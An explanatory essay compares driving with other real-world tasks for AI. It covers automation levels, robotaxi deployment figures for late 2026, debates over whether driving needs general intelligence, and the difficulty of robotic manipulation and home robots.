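# How hard driving is for AI compared with other real-world tasks, and what that implies for when driverless cars become common

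## What "driverless" and "difficult" mean, and where driverless cars run in late 2026

A driverless car is a car that software drives on public roads with nobody at the wheel. Research prototypes go back decades, but the public couldn't pay for a ride in a driverless car until around 2020, when Waymo offered them in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, and is still the largest operator in the United States. Tesla started a rival service in 2025, and several companies run fleets in China. Driverless cars that carry paying passengers are usually called robotaxis. They now operate in a dozen or so American cities but are unavailable in most of the country.

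People who build, study and forecast AI disagree about why driverless cars have taken so long and how much longer they will take to become common. Some think driving in open traffic requires much of what general AI, meaning AI that can do nearly any cognitive task a person can, would require. Others think driving is easier than most physical work, or attribute the delay to the reliability required, or to cost and law. They disagree partly about facts and partly because "driverless", "difficult" and "deployed" each have several meanings.

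### The driving task and the levels of automation

Driving consists of three steps, which a system repeats many times a second. The first is perception, which means turning raw sensor signals into a picture of the road that shows the position of every car, cyclist, kerb and traffic light, and the speed of everything that moves. Companies disagree about which sensors this takes. Tesla relies on cameras. Waymo's cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) opens with the lesson that cameras are not enough.

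Next the system has to predict what everyone else will do over the following few seconds. A man at the kerb with a phone may step out, and the system has to estimate how likely that is. His choice also depends on the car, since he is more likely to wait if it edges forward. Then the system has to choose a path and a speed that obey the law, avoid the likely dangers and still get the passenger somewhere. It can't give way to every conceivable hazard, because the car would then never set off. Many newer systems train one neural network to do all of this together, so there may be no separate part for each step, but the network still has to predict what others will do and choose how to drive.

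The industry uses a scale from SAE International, an association of engineers, to describe how much of the driving a machine does. The scale, set out in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), has six levels, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). A Level 4 system drives without a human driver, but only in stated places and conditions. A Level 5 system can do so anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. A system's operating domain, which engineering texts call its "operational design domain", is the set of places, speeds, weather and hours it was designed for. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the same scale, gives as examples a feature for freeway traffic jams and another for a particular neighborhood in good weather.

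All robotaxis today are Level 4. Companies set the limits of their cars' domains and can reverse those decisions. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in 2026 and began to return to them at the end of July, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars stayed at Level 4 throughout, while their domain shrank and then began to expand again.

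At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, as in the traffic-jam assistants described in the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Levels of Automation*, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its domain, but a person must be ready to take over when something fails. If a Level 4 system fails, it must bring the car to a safe state without a person's help. SAE International calls this state a "minimal risk condition".

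Under the standard, a level describes the feature in use, not the car, so the same car can be at Level 2 on one trip and Level 4 on the next. The level also depends on the role the designers gave the person, whatever the person actually does, so a driver who falls asleep while using a Level 2 system is still the driver and is negligent. Tesla sells private owners a feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which they have to supervise, and it also runs the Model Y, one of the cars it sells them, as a robotaxi. The claim that Teslas drive themselves can therefore be true of one Model Y and false of another.

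Two kinds of human helper make it harder still to say whether a car is driverless. A safety driver is a person in the car, or following it, who is ready to take over. While one is there, outsiders can't tell whether the system would have coped alone. Remote assistants are staff elsewhere who respond to a car's queries or suggest a path when its software is uncertain. By Hubbard's reading of state data, they step in about four times per hundred Waymo rides in California. Engineers still count a car that stops for remote help as driverless because it has to do its own emergency braking.

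### Four senses of "difficult"

When people call driving hard, they may mean the ability needed for ordinary driving, such as keeping a lane, stopping at a light or turning left across traffic. By this measure, driving is a modest skill that most teenagers learn in tens of hours of practice. Software handled staged town traffic as early as 2007, in a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held on a disused air base in California.

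Driving demands much higher reliability. Waymo publishes a comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers on similar streets in the same cities. Its human benchmark is 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or worse per million miles, or one in nearly five million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would take about 400 years to drive that far. Engineers count reliability in nines. Three nines is 99.9%, and each additional nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Measured per mile, the human benchmark is between six and seven nines. A system with only three would have a serious crash every thousand miles, or about once a month for that same driver.

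In a third sense, a task is difficult if it is hard to learn, because data and practice are scarce or because mistakes during practice do too much harm. People drive an enormous amount and cameras can record them, so examples of ordinary driving are plentiful. What remains to be learned is how to handle situations so rare that a system meets few or none of them in training, though a large fleet meets them often. Waymo took ten years to drive its first ten million miles on public roads, as Kothari recounts in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, so its engineers could have expected to see a once-in-ten-million-miles event once in that decade. Waymo had driven over 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026, according to its series of short updates, *From the road* (2026), and 271.3 million by the end of June. At about 50 million miles a quarter,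 the same event would happen about five times every three months.

Because serious crashes are rare, it also takes many miles to show that driverless cars are safe. To show with 95% confidence that its cars have serious crashes no more often than the human benchmark, a company would need about 14 million miles of driving, even if they had no serious crashes (three divided by 0.21 per million miles). That is more than Waymo drove in its first decade.

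Finally, "difficult" can refer to the time and money needed to turn a first demonstration into a product. Waymo's work began inside Google in 2009. The company raised another $16 billion in February 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*), and in October it took out its first loan, for $5 billion. A task can be difficult in this sense without being intellectually deep. Fleets also need depots, permits and people to clean the cars.

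A task can be difficult in one of these four senses and easy in another. A robot that folds laundry needs better hands than any car does, but dropping one shirt in fifty matters little, so the task demands a lot of ability and not much reliability. Driving looks closer to the reverse. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about robotaxis and still disagree about whether driving is hard, because one is thinking of the average mile and the other of the worst mile in five million. Forecasts have the same problem. If permits and depots are holding up a product, knowing that better AI will soon handle the average mile does little to help predict when the product will arrive.

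### What counts as "deployed"

Predictions that driverless cars will "arrive" by some year need a similar sorting, because the word covers a long climb.

The lowest level is a demonstration, in which one car drives one route, usually with a safety driver. It shows that the car can handle ordinary cases, but almost nothing about its reliability. The three-nines system above, which has a serious crash every thousand miles, would complete a twenty-mile demonstration without a serious crash about 98% of the time.

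Service in one city is a much larger claim, though it may cover only a small part of the city. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, cites Bloomberg figures that put Waymo's service area in Houston at 50 square miles, in a city of more than 600. A launch may also not open the service to everyone. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, describes how Waymo launched in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026 by gradually admitting people from a sign-up list of tens of thousands. According to Waymo's *From the road* (2026), it was not until 14 October that anyone in San Diego, Tampa or San Antonio could download the app and ride. Companies can also have permission to operate in places they don't yet serve. Waymo's latest California filing lists 6,298 census tracts in 18 counties, up from 1,796 in five. Hubbard reads this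 as a statement of intent, since the state redacts the number of trips in each tract.

Service in fifty large cities would be a national business and would include places with snow and ice for months of the year. Wide deployment goes further and means that driverless travel is available to most people in a country at ordinary prices. Level 4 cars could provide this without reaching Level 5, as long as their operating domain covered the places where most people live and go, and enough cars were nearby at a fare people would pay.

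Andrej Karpathy, who led AI work at Tesla until 2022, has offered a stricter test, under which the job is finished when people don't have to get a driver's license. Wide deployment alone wouldn't meet it, because a family that can take a robotaxi to work and school all week still needs somebody who can drive if they visit a cabin outside the domain. Karpathy's test comes close to requiring Level 5, so someone who applies it can call driverless cars distant even though they are already familiar to a resident of Phoenix.

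### Where the cars are in December 2026

Compton counts 14 American cities with Waymo service after the September launches, while Hong counts 15 at the end of October, with 15 more "up next". Herger attributes the difference to whether a list counts San José separately from the San Francisco Bay Area. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, Waymo said its new money would help it enter more than 20 additional cities during the year, some of them abroad. By late October it had added about nine, all American. It is also expanding quickly within cities. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a single week's expansion in October, across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. Herger's September list adds up to roughly 1,600 square miles, so with the October additions Waymo covers an area about the size of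 Delaware.

According to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October and gave more than half a million paid rides a week, or about 18 rides per car per day. State data put California at about 357,000 rides a week in September, which would be around 70% of the national total if that total is close to half a million. Waymo's claim to 15 cities is fair, but most of its business is still in the Bay Area and Los Angeles.

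It is harder to tell how much of Tesla's robotaxi driving is driverless. On 2 December 2026 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had covered 10 million "autonomous" miles, but Kothari points out that it did not say whether this includes miles with a safety driver, or test miles from before paid rides began. The service started in June 2025 with ten or twelve supervised cars. It now has more than 1,300 cars, according to Robotaxi Tracker, a website that combines public records with sightings from volunteers. Some of these are Cybercabs, a two-seat model with no steering wheel or pedals for a safety driver to use. Tesla has not said how many of the 10 million miles the Cybercabs drove.

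| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Where | 15 US cities (Hong, 30 October) | Mostly Texas and Florida; Cybercabs in Austin and Dallas, and in Miami from 10 December (Kothari, 2 December) |
| Cars | About 4,000 (Stumpf, 20 October, from a Semafor report) | Over 1,300, partly crowd-sourced (Kothari) |
| Paid rides a week | Over 500,000 (Stumpf) | Not in the December announcement |
| Miles | 271.3 million with no human driver, to the end of June (Waymo) | 10 million "autonomous"; driverless share unclear (Kothari) |
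| Next step | 8,000 cars by the end of 2026, 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, from Semafor) | A Model Y without steering wheel or pedals (Kothari) |

Waymo's mileage has grown since June and had passed 300 million miles by 29 October, according to Fraga (2026) in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*. That fits the state data, since Waymo drove 33 million miles in California alone between July and September.

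Zoox, which Amazon owns, also runs a driverless service. It opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, using a small vehicle that Zoox designed without a driver's seat. In China the main operators are Apollo Go, which belongs to the search company Baidu, and the start-ups Pony.ai and WeRide. Baidu reported that Apollo Go was providing about 250,000 driverless rides a week in autumn 2025. That figure is a year old and a poor guide to current ridership, but it was in the same range as Waymo's at the time, so counting only American rides leaves out a large share of the world's driverless travel.

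Driverless cars still do only a tiny share of all driving. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, and Waymo, at 50 million miles a quarter, accounts for roughly one mile in every 16,000. If Waymo reaches 20,000 cars by the end of 2027, and each drives as much as one does now, its share would rise to about one mile in 3,000.

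## The view that driving requires much of general intelligence

One explanation for that small share, 17 years after Google started work, is that driving in open traffic requires much of what general AI would require. If so, the job was much larger than it looked to human drivers, and the engineers were never a few fixes away from finishing it.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, publicly came round to this view in July 2021. After a Tesla owner teased him about his April promise to release new driving software widely in "two weeks", Musk answered that generalised self-driving "requires solving a large part of real-world AI" and that he hadn't expected it to be so hard, Information Age (2021) reported. He added that "Nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality." A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a situation can vary. A street can vary in its weather, road markings, cyclists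 and fallen cargo, whereas a chess position varies mainly in which piece stands on which of 64 squares.

Musk had given a reason earlier that year. Quoted in Fox Business' *Tesla’s Elon Musk on why self-driving cars are not mainstream yet*, he described the road system as "designed for biological neural nets with optical imagers", meaning brains with eyes. Lane markings, a police officer's wave and a nod from another driver are all meant for somebody who sees and understands roughly as people do. By this reasoning, a machine that replaces the driver would need much the same abilities.

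"A large part of real-world AI" is vague, but it means less than all of general AI. Others make a bolder claim about a smaller part of driving.

### Rare events and other people

People who hold this view accept that software can now do the ordinary driving that most people do on familiar trips while thinking about something else. They say the difficulty comes when something looks wrong and the driver has to think. Each odd event is rare, but there is no limit to the kinds that can occur, so engineers can't prepare a system for every one. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, gives the example of a parade. The contributor says a driver who has hardly ever met one can still reason about what is going on, whereas the systems "are just memorizing things". Some people call these rare cases "AGI-complete", meaning that a machine able to handle all of them could do nearly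 everything else as well.

The second half of the case is that other people are hard to predict. In *The Masterminds Behind Toyota's Self-Driving Cars*, an interview with Ross from around 2020, Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota Research Institute, argued that predicting what people will do was by far the most troublesome part of driving. In his example, a driver can be fairly sure that a mother holding a child's hand at a red light won't cross, but can't be as sure about two teenagers with skateboards at the same corner. The driver sees this at once from knowing what it is like to be a teenager, without having studied 100,000 of them. Pratt said engineers could train a network on that contrast, but they would have to think of it first. His colleague Wolfram Burgard added that people had tried writing such rules by hand and had found them very hard to adjust and sometimes contradictory.

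Six years later, the half about other people looks weaker. Waymo's cars have driven many millions of miles in San Francisco, around plenty of skateboarders. The networks may have learned enough about teenagers from examples, or slowing down near anyone who might step out may achieve most of what understanding them would. Pratt partly expected this. He thought driverless cars would first come to cities at low speeds, where a car can safely stop, and he said that nothing showed the full problem to be impossible.

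### The twenty-hour argument

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, and now chairs a start-up called Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs. For years he has made an argument that starts from how people learn to drive. Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026) covers a version he gave at a summit in India in February 2026.

A 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. In *Learning From Observation*, LeCun estimated that machines need hundreds of thousands of hours with imitation learning, in which a system copies human drivers, and millions with reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and reward. Those are at least ten thousand and a hundred thousand times the teenager's practice, respectively, so people must have some basic way of learning that machines lack. LeCun told the summit that "we're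 missing something big still".

LeCun thinks the missing thing is a world model, which he described to James Manyika, a Google executive, in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). A world model takes the present state of things and a possible action, and predicts the state that would follow. Anyone who has one can plan by choosing an outcome and searching for a sequence of imagined actions that leads to it. Babies build theirs early and mostly by watching. According to LeCun, most six-month-olds haven't grasped that everything falls, babies test this at about eight months by throwing toys off their highchairs, and ten-month-olds understand it.

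A driver with a world model can learn some lessons without practice, because it can imagine results such as a skid. In a 2022 paper quoted by Futurism, LeCun wrote that a car might otherwise need thousands of trials of reinforcement learning to find out that taking a turn too fast ends badly.

People often overstate LeCun's claim. He thinks a car needs the ability to handle messy physical situations, which house cats and squirrels have and present AI mostly lacks, rather than a human-level mind. He also objects to the phrase "general intelligence" because he considers human intelligence "very specialized". AI may be starting to gain the ability he describes. By July 2026 he was saying that AMI's video models could already spot when something impossible happens on screen, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

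### What the teenager already knows

The obvious reply is that the teenager doesn't start from nothing. By 17, at 14 waking hours a day, the teenager has spent nearly 90,000 hours learning how things move, what people want and what a wet road feels like underfoot. In machine learning terms, the 20 hours are "fine-tuning", a short course of special training, after a long "pretraining" on everything else. If the earlier hours count, LeCun's hundreds of thousands of hours of imitation learning are perhaps two to ten times the teenager's total, rather than ten thousand times.

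That refutes the crude version of the argument, that people simply learn faster than machines. But LeCun's own version takes the teenager's childhood into account. When asked at the summit what a 17-year-old is being taught, he answered by talking about babies. He objects that no machine can draw on years of general experience to learn a skill like driving with a little practice.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes the same point in an online exchange with someone who had made the pretraining reply. He argues that if any existing learning algorithm spent the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then had 30 hours in a real car, it still couldn't drive like a person. If it could, he says, somebody would have done this already, since it would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have been doing.

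Byrnes's opponent grants that some ideas are still missing but thinks hardware is much of the problem. They give about a 60% chance that an existing type of algorithm, greatly enlarged and with roughly two years of varied driving experience, could drive as well as a person. It would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a Tesla. This is a reasonable guess about cars, but it doesn't meet Byrnes's challenge, which allowed 30 hours of driving experience, because two years of round-the-clock driving is about 17,500 hours.

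*AD-E2E-JEPA* (Choromanska, September 2026) tested the alternative, using world models of the kind LeCun favours, which predict the future in a simplified form that leaves out irrelevant detail such as leaves moving in the wind. The test used no driving policy, meaning a network trained to choose actions. Instead, the world model received the real view from a later moment as its goal, predicted where each of several thousand candidate paths would lead, and picked the one whose predicted result best matched the goal. The goals were 20 metres away on average, and the model ended up 2.8 metres from them, or 4.0 metres when it had only 256 paths to choose from. A traffic lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so an error of that size could put a car in the wrong lane, although some of the error may be along the lane, where it would do less harm. Predicting the results of the 256 paths took 0.8 seconds,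 in which a car at 30 miles an hour travels about 11 metres.

The same kind of pretraining worked better as preparation for training a system to imitate drivers. It raised such a system's score on a standard benchmark from 80.2 to 85.4. General learning from observation therefore already helps a machine to drive, but it is a long way from replacing imitation training.

LeCun himself conceded in a 2022 ZDNET interview, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, that it's "entirely possible that we'll have level-five autonomous cars without common sense". He said companies would have to map the whole world, write special behaviour for odd situations by hand and collect data on all the strange things that happen on roads. He guessed that this would work with enough money and time, though the result would be brittle. He expected a better approach to replace it eventually,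 much as neural networks replaced hand-built image recognition after 2012. The common sense in that approach, he said, wouldn't have to be at human level.

This concession matters more than the reply about childhood. In a lecture at Columbia Engineering, LeCun said that existing driverless cars "cheat", and the 2022 interview suggests what he meant. That is a serious charge to a scientist who wants to know how minds learn, but a passenger has no reason to care. If heavy engineering can reach Level 5 without common sense, the 20-hour argument shows that the present route is clumsy and expensive, but not whether it will succeed.

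### Two opposite lessons from the missing cars

People have drawn two opposite conclusions about general AI from the slow arrival of driverless cars. One is that general AI must be a long way off, because driving is only a small part of what it would have to do and rich companies still haven't finished that part after years of effort. The roboticist Rodney Brooks connected the two topics in 2019, when he put slipping dates for driverless cars under a headline about general AI.

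The other conclusion is that driving requires something close to general AI. If so, the absence of cars that can drive anywhere shows only that general AI hasn't arrived, not how long it will take. Somebody who holds this view should expect those cars at about the same time as general AI, whether that is within three years or in 2060.

Events in November 2026 made the first of these harder to defend. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude, as Zoom Tech's *La super-intelligence est-elle déjà parmi nous ?* recounts. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. In the same week Anthropic and OpenAI posted rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in the theory of computation, five hours apart, according to Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering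 the Singularity* (2026). On 22 November Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived.

LeCun replied that he had learned that day that we have superintelligence but still no Level 5 cars (Andhrajyothy, 2026). He again brought up the 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, and called an AI that can't drive "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026). In February, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides, he had made a broader claim at the summit in India, that "we don't even have self-driving cars".

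This is a fair reply to Musk, since superintelligence ought to include driving, but it is no longer a strong reason to think general AI is distant. Failure at an easy task rules out success at harder ones only if AI masters tasks in roughly the order in which people find them hard. AI has now found a proof that had defeated mathematicians since 1859, but it still cannot drive everywhere a teenager can. LeCun has himself explained why, reminding Manyika that a $30 gadget can beat most of us at chess and, in India, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who observed that some of the tasks people find hardest are easy for machines and some of the easiest are very hard. AI's incomplete progress on driving is therefore little evidence of how soon it will do most other kinds of thinking.

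The lack of a driverless product may still show that general AI isn't complete. Musk's forecasts now separate thinking from physical work. On 31 August 2026 he predicted superhuman AI by the end of 2027 at anything digital "that doesn't require shaping atoms", in a post that Marcus (2026) quotes with some scorn in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*. Driving involves both, but the driver's physical work is only turning a wheel and pressing two pedals. The rest is seeing, predicting and deciding, which an AI that could do nearly any cognitive task should be able to do. But the lack of a product doesn't prove that AI lacks the ability, because the strongest models run in data centres and a car has to decide in a fraction of a second on its onboard computer. A model might understand a strange junction well and still be no use for driving through it.

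Robotaxis are evidence against the second conclusion, that driving is about as hard as general AI. Waymo was selling driverless rides in the Phoenix area about two years before ChatGPT came out. If all driving required general AI, those cars could not have worked without it.

The one reasonable defense of this view is that Waymo's cars in California still get help from remote assistants a few times in every hundred rides, so they can draw on human general intelligence. This supports a weaker version of the view, in which software does the ordinary driving and people handle situations that take real understanding, if the assistants mostly help with such situations, but not if they mostly confirm what the software already had right.

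### What the view can still claim about Level 5

When something unusual happens on the road, a driver has to avoid hitting anything and also get past it. Avoiding a crash usually takes much less understanding. A car that can't recognise a parade can still detect that people are filling the road, and stop. To get past, the driver may have to realise that the marshal's wave is meant for this car, or that a side street will do instead. A Level 4 car can stop somewhere safe and let a person resolve the situation, so it is delayed but doesn't have to solve a hard reasoning problem. This is the main reason Level 4 service could start without general AI, and it also explains why companies chose places where stopping causes little trouble.

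A Level 5 car has to cope wherever a person could, including on a mountain road with no phone signal and nobody to ask. Its engineers can't rule out hard situations by limiting where or in what conditions it drives, so the argument from rare events still applies. However, Level 5 requires only what a person could manage, so failing in some of the most frightening cases wouldn't disqualify a car. Pratt mentioned a mattress coming off the roof of a car on a highway, and remarked that terrible things then happen even to human drivers.

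Handling everything else may take a broad grasp of how objects behave and what people intend, or a vast amount of engineering in place of it. Neither amounts to general AI, because a Level 5 car would never have to draft a contract or prove a theorem, and AI has learned to do both without learning to drive. Musk's 2021 phrase, "a large part of real-world AI", fits Level 5 better than the stronger claim that driving is as hard as general AI, which has little evidence behind it.

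The continued absence of Level 5 cars is also weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because hardly any company has a reason to build them. Robotaxi firms earn their money where there are many riders, and a car that could also drive a logging track in Alaska would bring in almost nothing extra. Musk once promised Level 5 Teslas for 2021, but the newspaper Andhrajyothy now reports him as saying that Tesla's cars don't need it. If that report is accurate, he has given up on the hard problem of generalised self-driving rather than solved it.

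A better test of this view is how much work a company has to do before its cars can drive in a new place. A teenager who learned to drive in Phoenix can drive in Tampa on the first day. Cars that could do the same without preparation would have something like the ability LeCun says is missing, whatever their official level. Waymo has added cities far more quickly in 2026 than it added its first few, but that could be because it has become better at preparing for them.

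## The view that driving is easier than most physical work

Many roboticists rank driving among the easier physical jobs people do. They think it is harder to load an unfamiliar dishwasher, button a small child's coat or find the light switch in a dark room, though a teenager can do all of these without a lesson. They say robotaxis are ahead of robot butlers because driving is simpler.

### Moravec's paradox

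In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that in seeing and moving around it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old". The usual explanation for this, known as Moravec's paradox, is evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grasping for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has improved those abilities so much that they take no conscious effort. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and make many mistakes, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to beat them. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, added that people are least aware of what their minds do best, which leads them to underestimate how hard those things are.

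The paradox suggests, as a rough rule, that if people need lessons in a skill, evolution probably didn't prepare them for it, and it should be among the easier ones to automate. Driving is a mixed case. Judging how fast something is approaching is an ancient ability, but steering a car with a wheel and pedals is only about a century old. By this rule, LeCun's 20 hours support the opposite conclusion, since a skill that takes any lessons at all is a little closer to chess than to walking.

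The evolutionary argument is plausible, but it doesn't measure how much harder one task is than another. The better reasons to think driving is easier than most physical work come from what driving involves.

### Why a car is a simple robot

At any moment, a driver makes only two choices, how sharply to turn and how hard to accelerate or brake. Robots built to do housework have many more controls. The H2, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, has 31 independent joints, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). If each control had only ten settings, a car would have a hundred options at any instant and the H2 would have 10³¹. No robot tries them one by one, but a learning system has to find the few useful movements among them. Musk's remark that nothing has more degrees of freedom than reality was about the street. A robot in a kitchen also has to deal with a varied world, and it has a more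 complicated body to control.

Streets are also more standardised than kitchens. Traffic engineers build roads with lanes of predictable width and the same red light everywhere, and the law settles who goes first, whereas each household arranges its kitchen differently. Driving does involve other people, some of them drunk or angry, which cleaning a bathroom does not. But the car mostly needs to predict where other vehicles will be in the next few seconds, whatever their drivers are thinking, and it can respond by slowing down, stopping or steering around them. A bathroom can be dirty in more ways than that, and each calls for a different movement.

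The biggest difference is that a car should touch nothing but the road, while hands have to touch things to do any work. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale* (2025), Brooks told an audience that robotics is about deciding which forces to apply and when, not about specifying a robot's motions, as newcomers think. He called the field "gated by physical contact". Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”* (2025), an editorial in the journal Science Robotics, that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. A car about two metres wide has some 75 centimetres to spare on each side of a 3.5-metre lane, roughly a thousand times as much. Contact also makes driving harder on ice or snow, where the grip of the tyres can change from one metre to the next.

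Cars also have an advantage in learning. In his talk *ML at Waymo* (2021), Drago Anguelov, then the company's head of research, pointed out that a Waymo car on the road also records the people driving around it, who are doing the job the car is being trained to do without Waymo having to hire them. Some drive much better than others, but Anguelov considered all of their driving useful for training, and he noted that some other branches of robotics have nothing like it. The supply is practically unlimited. Americans drive three trillion miles a year, which at an average of 30 miles an hour is more than 11 million years of driving, though sensors capture only a small fraction of it.

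Vincent Vanhoucke led Google's robotics team before he joined Waymo. According to TubeGraph's summary of an interview he gave in February 2025, he regards an autonomous car as a robot like any other, which takes in sensor data and produces movements, but he saw driving as further along than the rest of robotics. Roboticists were still trying to get ordinary behaviour right, such as picking up an object or making coffee. Ordinary driving already worked well enough to sell, and Waymo's trouble was with rare cases.

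### The 100,000-year data gap

Goldberg's editorial puts a number on the shortage of examples for robots that handle things. He starts from the text and images used to train large models that work with both language and pictures. A person would need on the order of 100,000 years to read and view it all. (Someone reading 240 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 126 million words a year, so 100,000 years is around 12.6 trillion words.)

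To learn to fold a towel, a robot needs video paired with the exact commands that moved the motors. One way to get such data is teleoperation, in which a person repeatedly steers the robot through the task remotely while it records the position of every joint. The largest such collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of data, which many people and robots had taken a little under a year to record. At about that rate, collecting a training set the size of ChatGPT's would take 100,000 years.

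Cheaper sources of training data, such as simulation and online video, don't work well for handling objects. Simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or even do backflips, but the result of handling an object depends on tiny changes in contact, slight bending of materials and friction from microscopic roughness, which engineers can't measure or model accurately enough. Robots that learned in simulation therefore often fail with real objects. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it of people cooking or folding clothes, but nobody can yet recover precise three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Simulation works much better for driving because a car is supposed to avoid touching things, so the simulator doesn't need to model contact as precisely. By the time of Anguelov's talk, Waymo had driven 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation.

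Goldberg didn't mean the 100,000 years as a forecast, and he expects general-purpose robots to be common one day. The estimate assumes that robots need as much data as language models did and that collection stays at its 2025 pace. Both assumptions could be wrong, because robots can borrow a good deal of general knowledge from language models and collection could speed up. If people steered 10,000 robots for eight hours a day, they would record about 3,300 years of data annually and close the gap in 30 years. With 100,000 robots it would take three years. The time needed therefore depends on how many robots are working, but robots that aren't yet useful are hard to deploy in large numbers.

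Goldberg's way round this is to start with narrow jobs. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sort packages in warehouses and postal depots, so he has a stake in the answer, but the machines have a good record. Over four years they sorted more than 100 million packages and gathered 22 years of data, or about seven seconds a package. They drop a few packages an hour, perhaps one in 200, and a person steps in to help. That failure rate is fine for parcels, but Waymo could not run a service with cars that failed at one in 200 junctions.

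### Homes and care

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, reviewed household robots as they stood in August 2026. He knew of no laboratory robot that could get around nearly every American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He wrote that the homes in videos of humanoid robots are film sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody living in them.

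Robots are further behind in caring for people. Brooks had expected no robot before 2028 that could help an old person with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He now reports that no robot has been shown to do even one of them in a way that "works again and again". He also sees little progress on the seemingly simpler task of carrying a parcel from a van to a spot inside the front door. In 2019 a carmaker and a robot company released a film of a humanoid taking a parcel up three steps to a doorstep, and Brooks thinks robots are hardly closer today to doing even that for real. The small robots that bring food along the pavement need at least three people for each delivery: someone to load the robot, the customer to empty it and a remote operator on call.

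These are claims that something does not exist, so one good counterexample would refute them. They also come from a man who has bet publicly on slow progress and sells wheeled robots that compete with humanoids. The nearest counterexample seems to be a robot from the San Francisco start-up Physical Intelligence that by 2025 could go into a home it had never seen and try to clean the kitchen. That is impressive, but it is one room with no stairs. I know of nothing that comes close for care. Lifting a frail person out of bed takes constant contact with a soft body that moves unexpectedly, and dropping the person could kill them.

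Brooks's old company has nonetheless put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. A robot vacuum cleaner works much like a very small car. It moves across a flat floor, its main task is to cover the whole area without bumping into much, and someone frees it when it gets stuck.

### The case that robots can spread sooner anyway

Like Brooks, Sergey Levine, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, considers robotic manipulation harder than driving. In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it "a much, much harder problem" in some ways. He still expects manipulation to progress faster, because getting started can be easier even when the problem is harder.

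His reason is that mistakes do more harm in driving. No parent would let a five-year-old drive, but many would let a child wash the dishes unsupervised and accept a broken plate. When a robot folds a T-shirt badly, the mistake is obvious, and the robot can fold the shirt again and learn from the mistake. A car can rarely correct a serious mistake. A robot can therefore begin with one narrow task, such as making coffee, and take on more as it improves, until it runs the coffee shop. Levine calls this a flywheel, because robots gather experience as they work and use it to improve. He told the journalist Brian Heater on the podcast Automated that getting real-world data by deploying robots is a lot easier than researchers tend to assume.

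Patel asked why robots wouldn't repeat the history of driverless cars, which gave good demonstrations years before anyone could buy a ride. Levine answered that engineers in 2009 had neither dependable machine vision nor a way to give a machine common sense. Today's language models can guess what will happen to somebody who walks past a sign warning of a slippery floor. Household robots can also use such models better than cars can, because a robot holding a towel can wait several seconds for a reply from a data centre.

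Levine and Brooks therefore disagree mainly about whether a robot can be useful while it still fails often. In September 2025, Levine hoped robots would be doing something people really wanted within one or two years, and his median estimate was five years for a robot that could run a house on its own.

### Robots at work in 2026

By October 2026 people could buy a humanoid robot for the home, but it didn't do the housework by itself. NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month. In July, Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported that operators would steer it at first. In October the Russian magazine Computerra described it as on sale and controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. Hardware is no longer the obvious obstacle, since NEO's hands have a sense of touch and control their own force, but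 Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, concluded that the robot still needed reliable autonomy for everyday chores.

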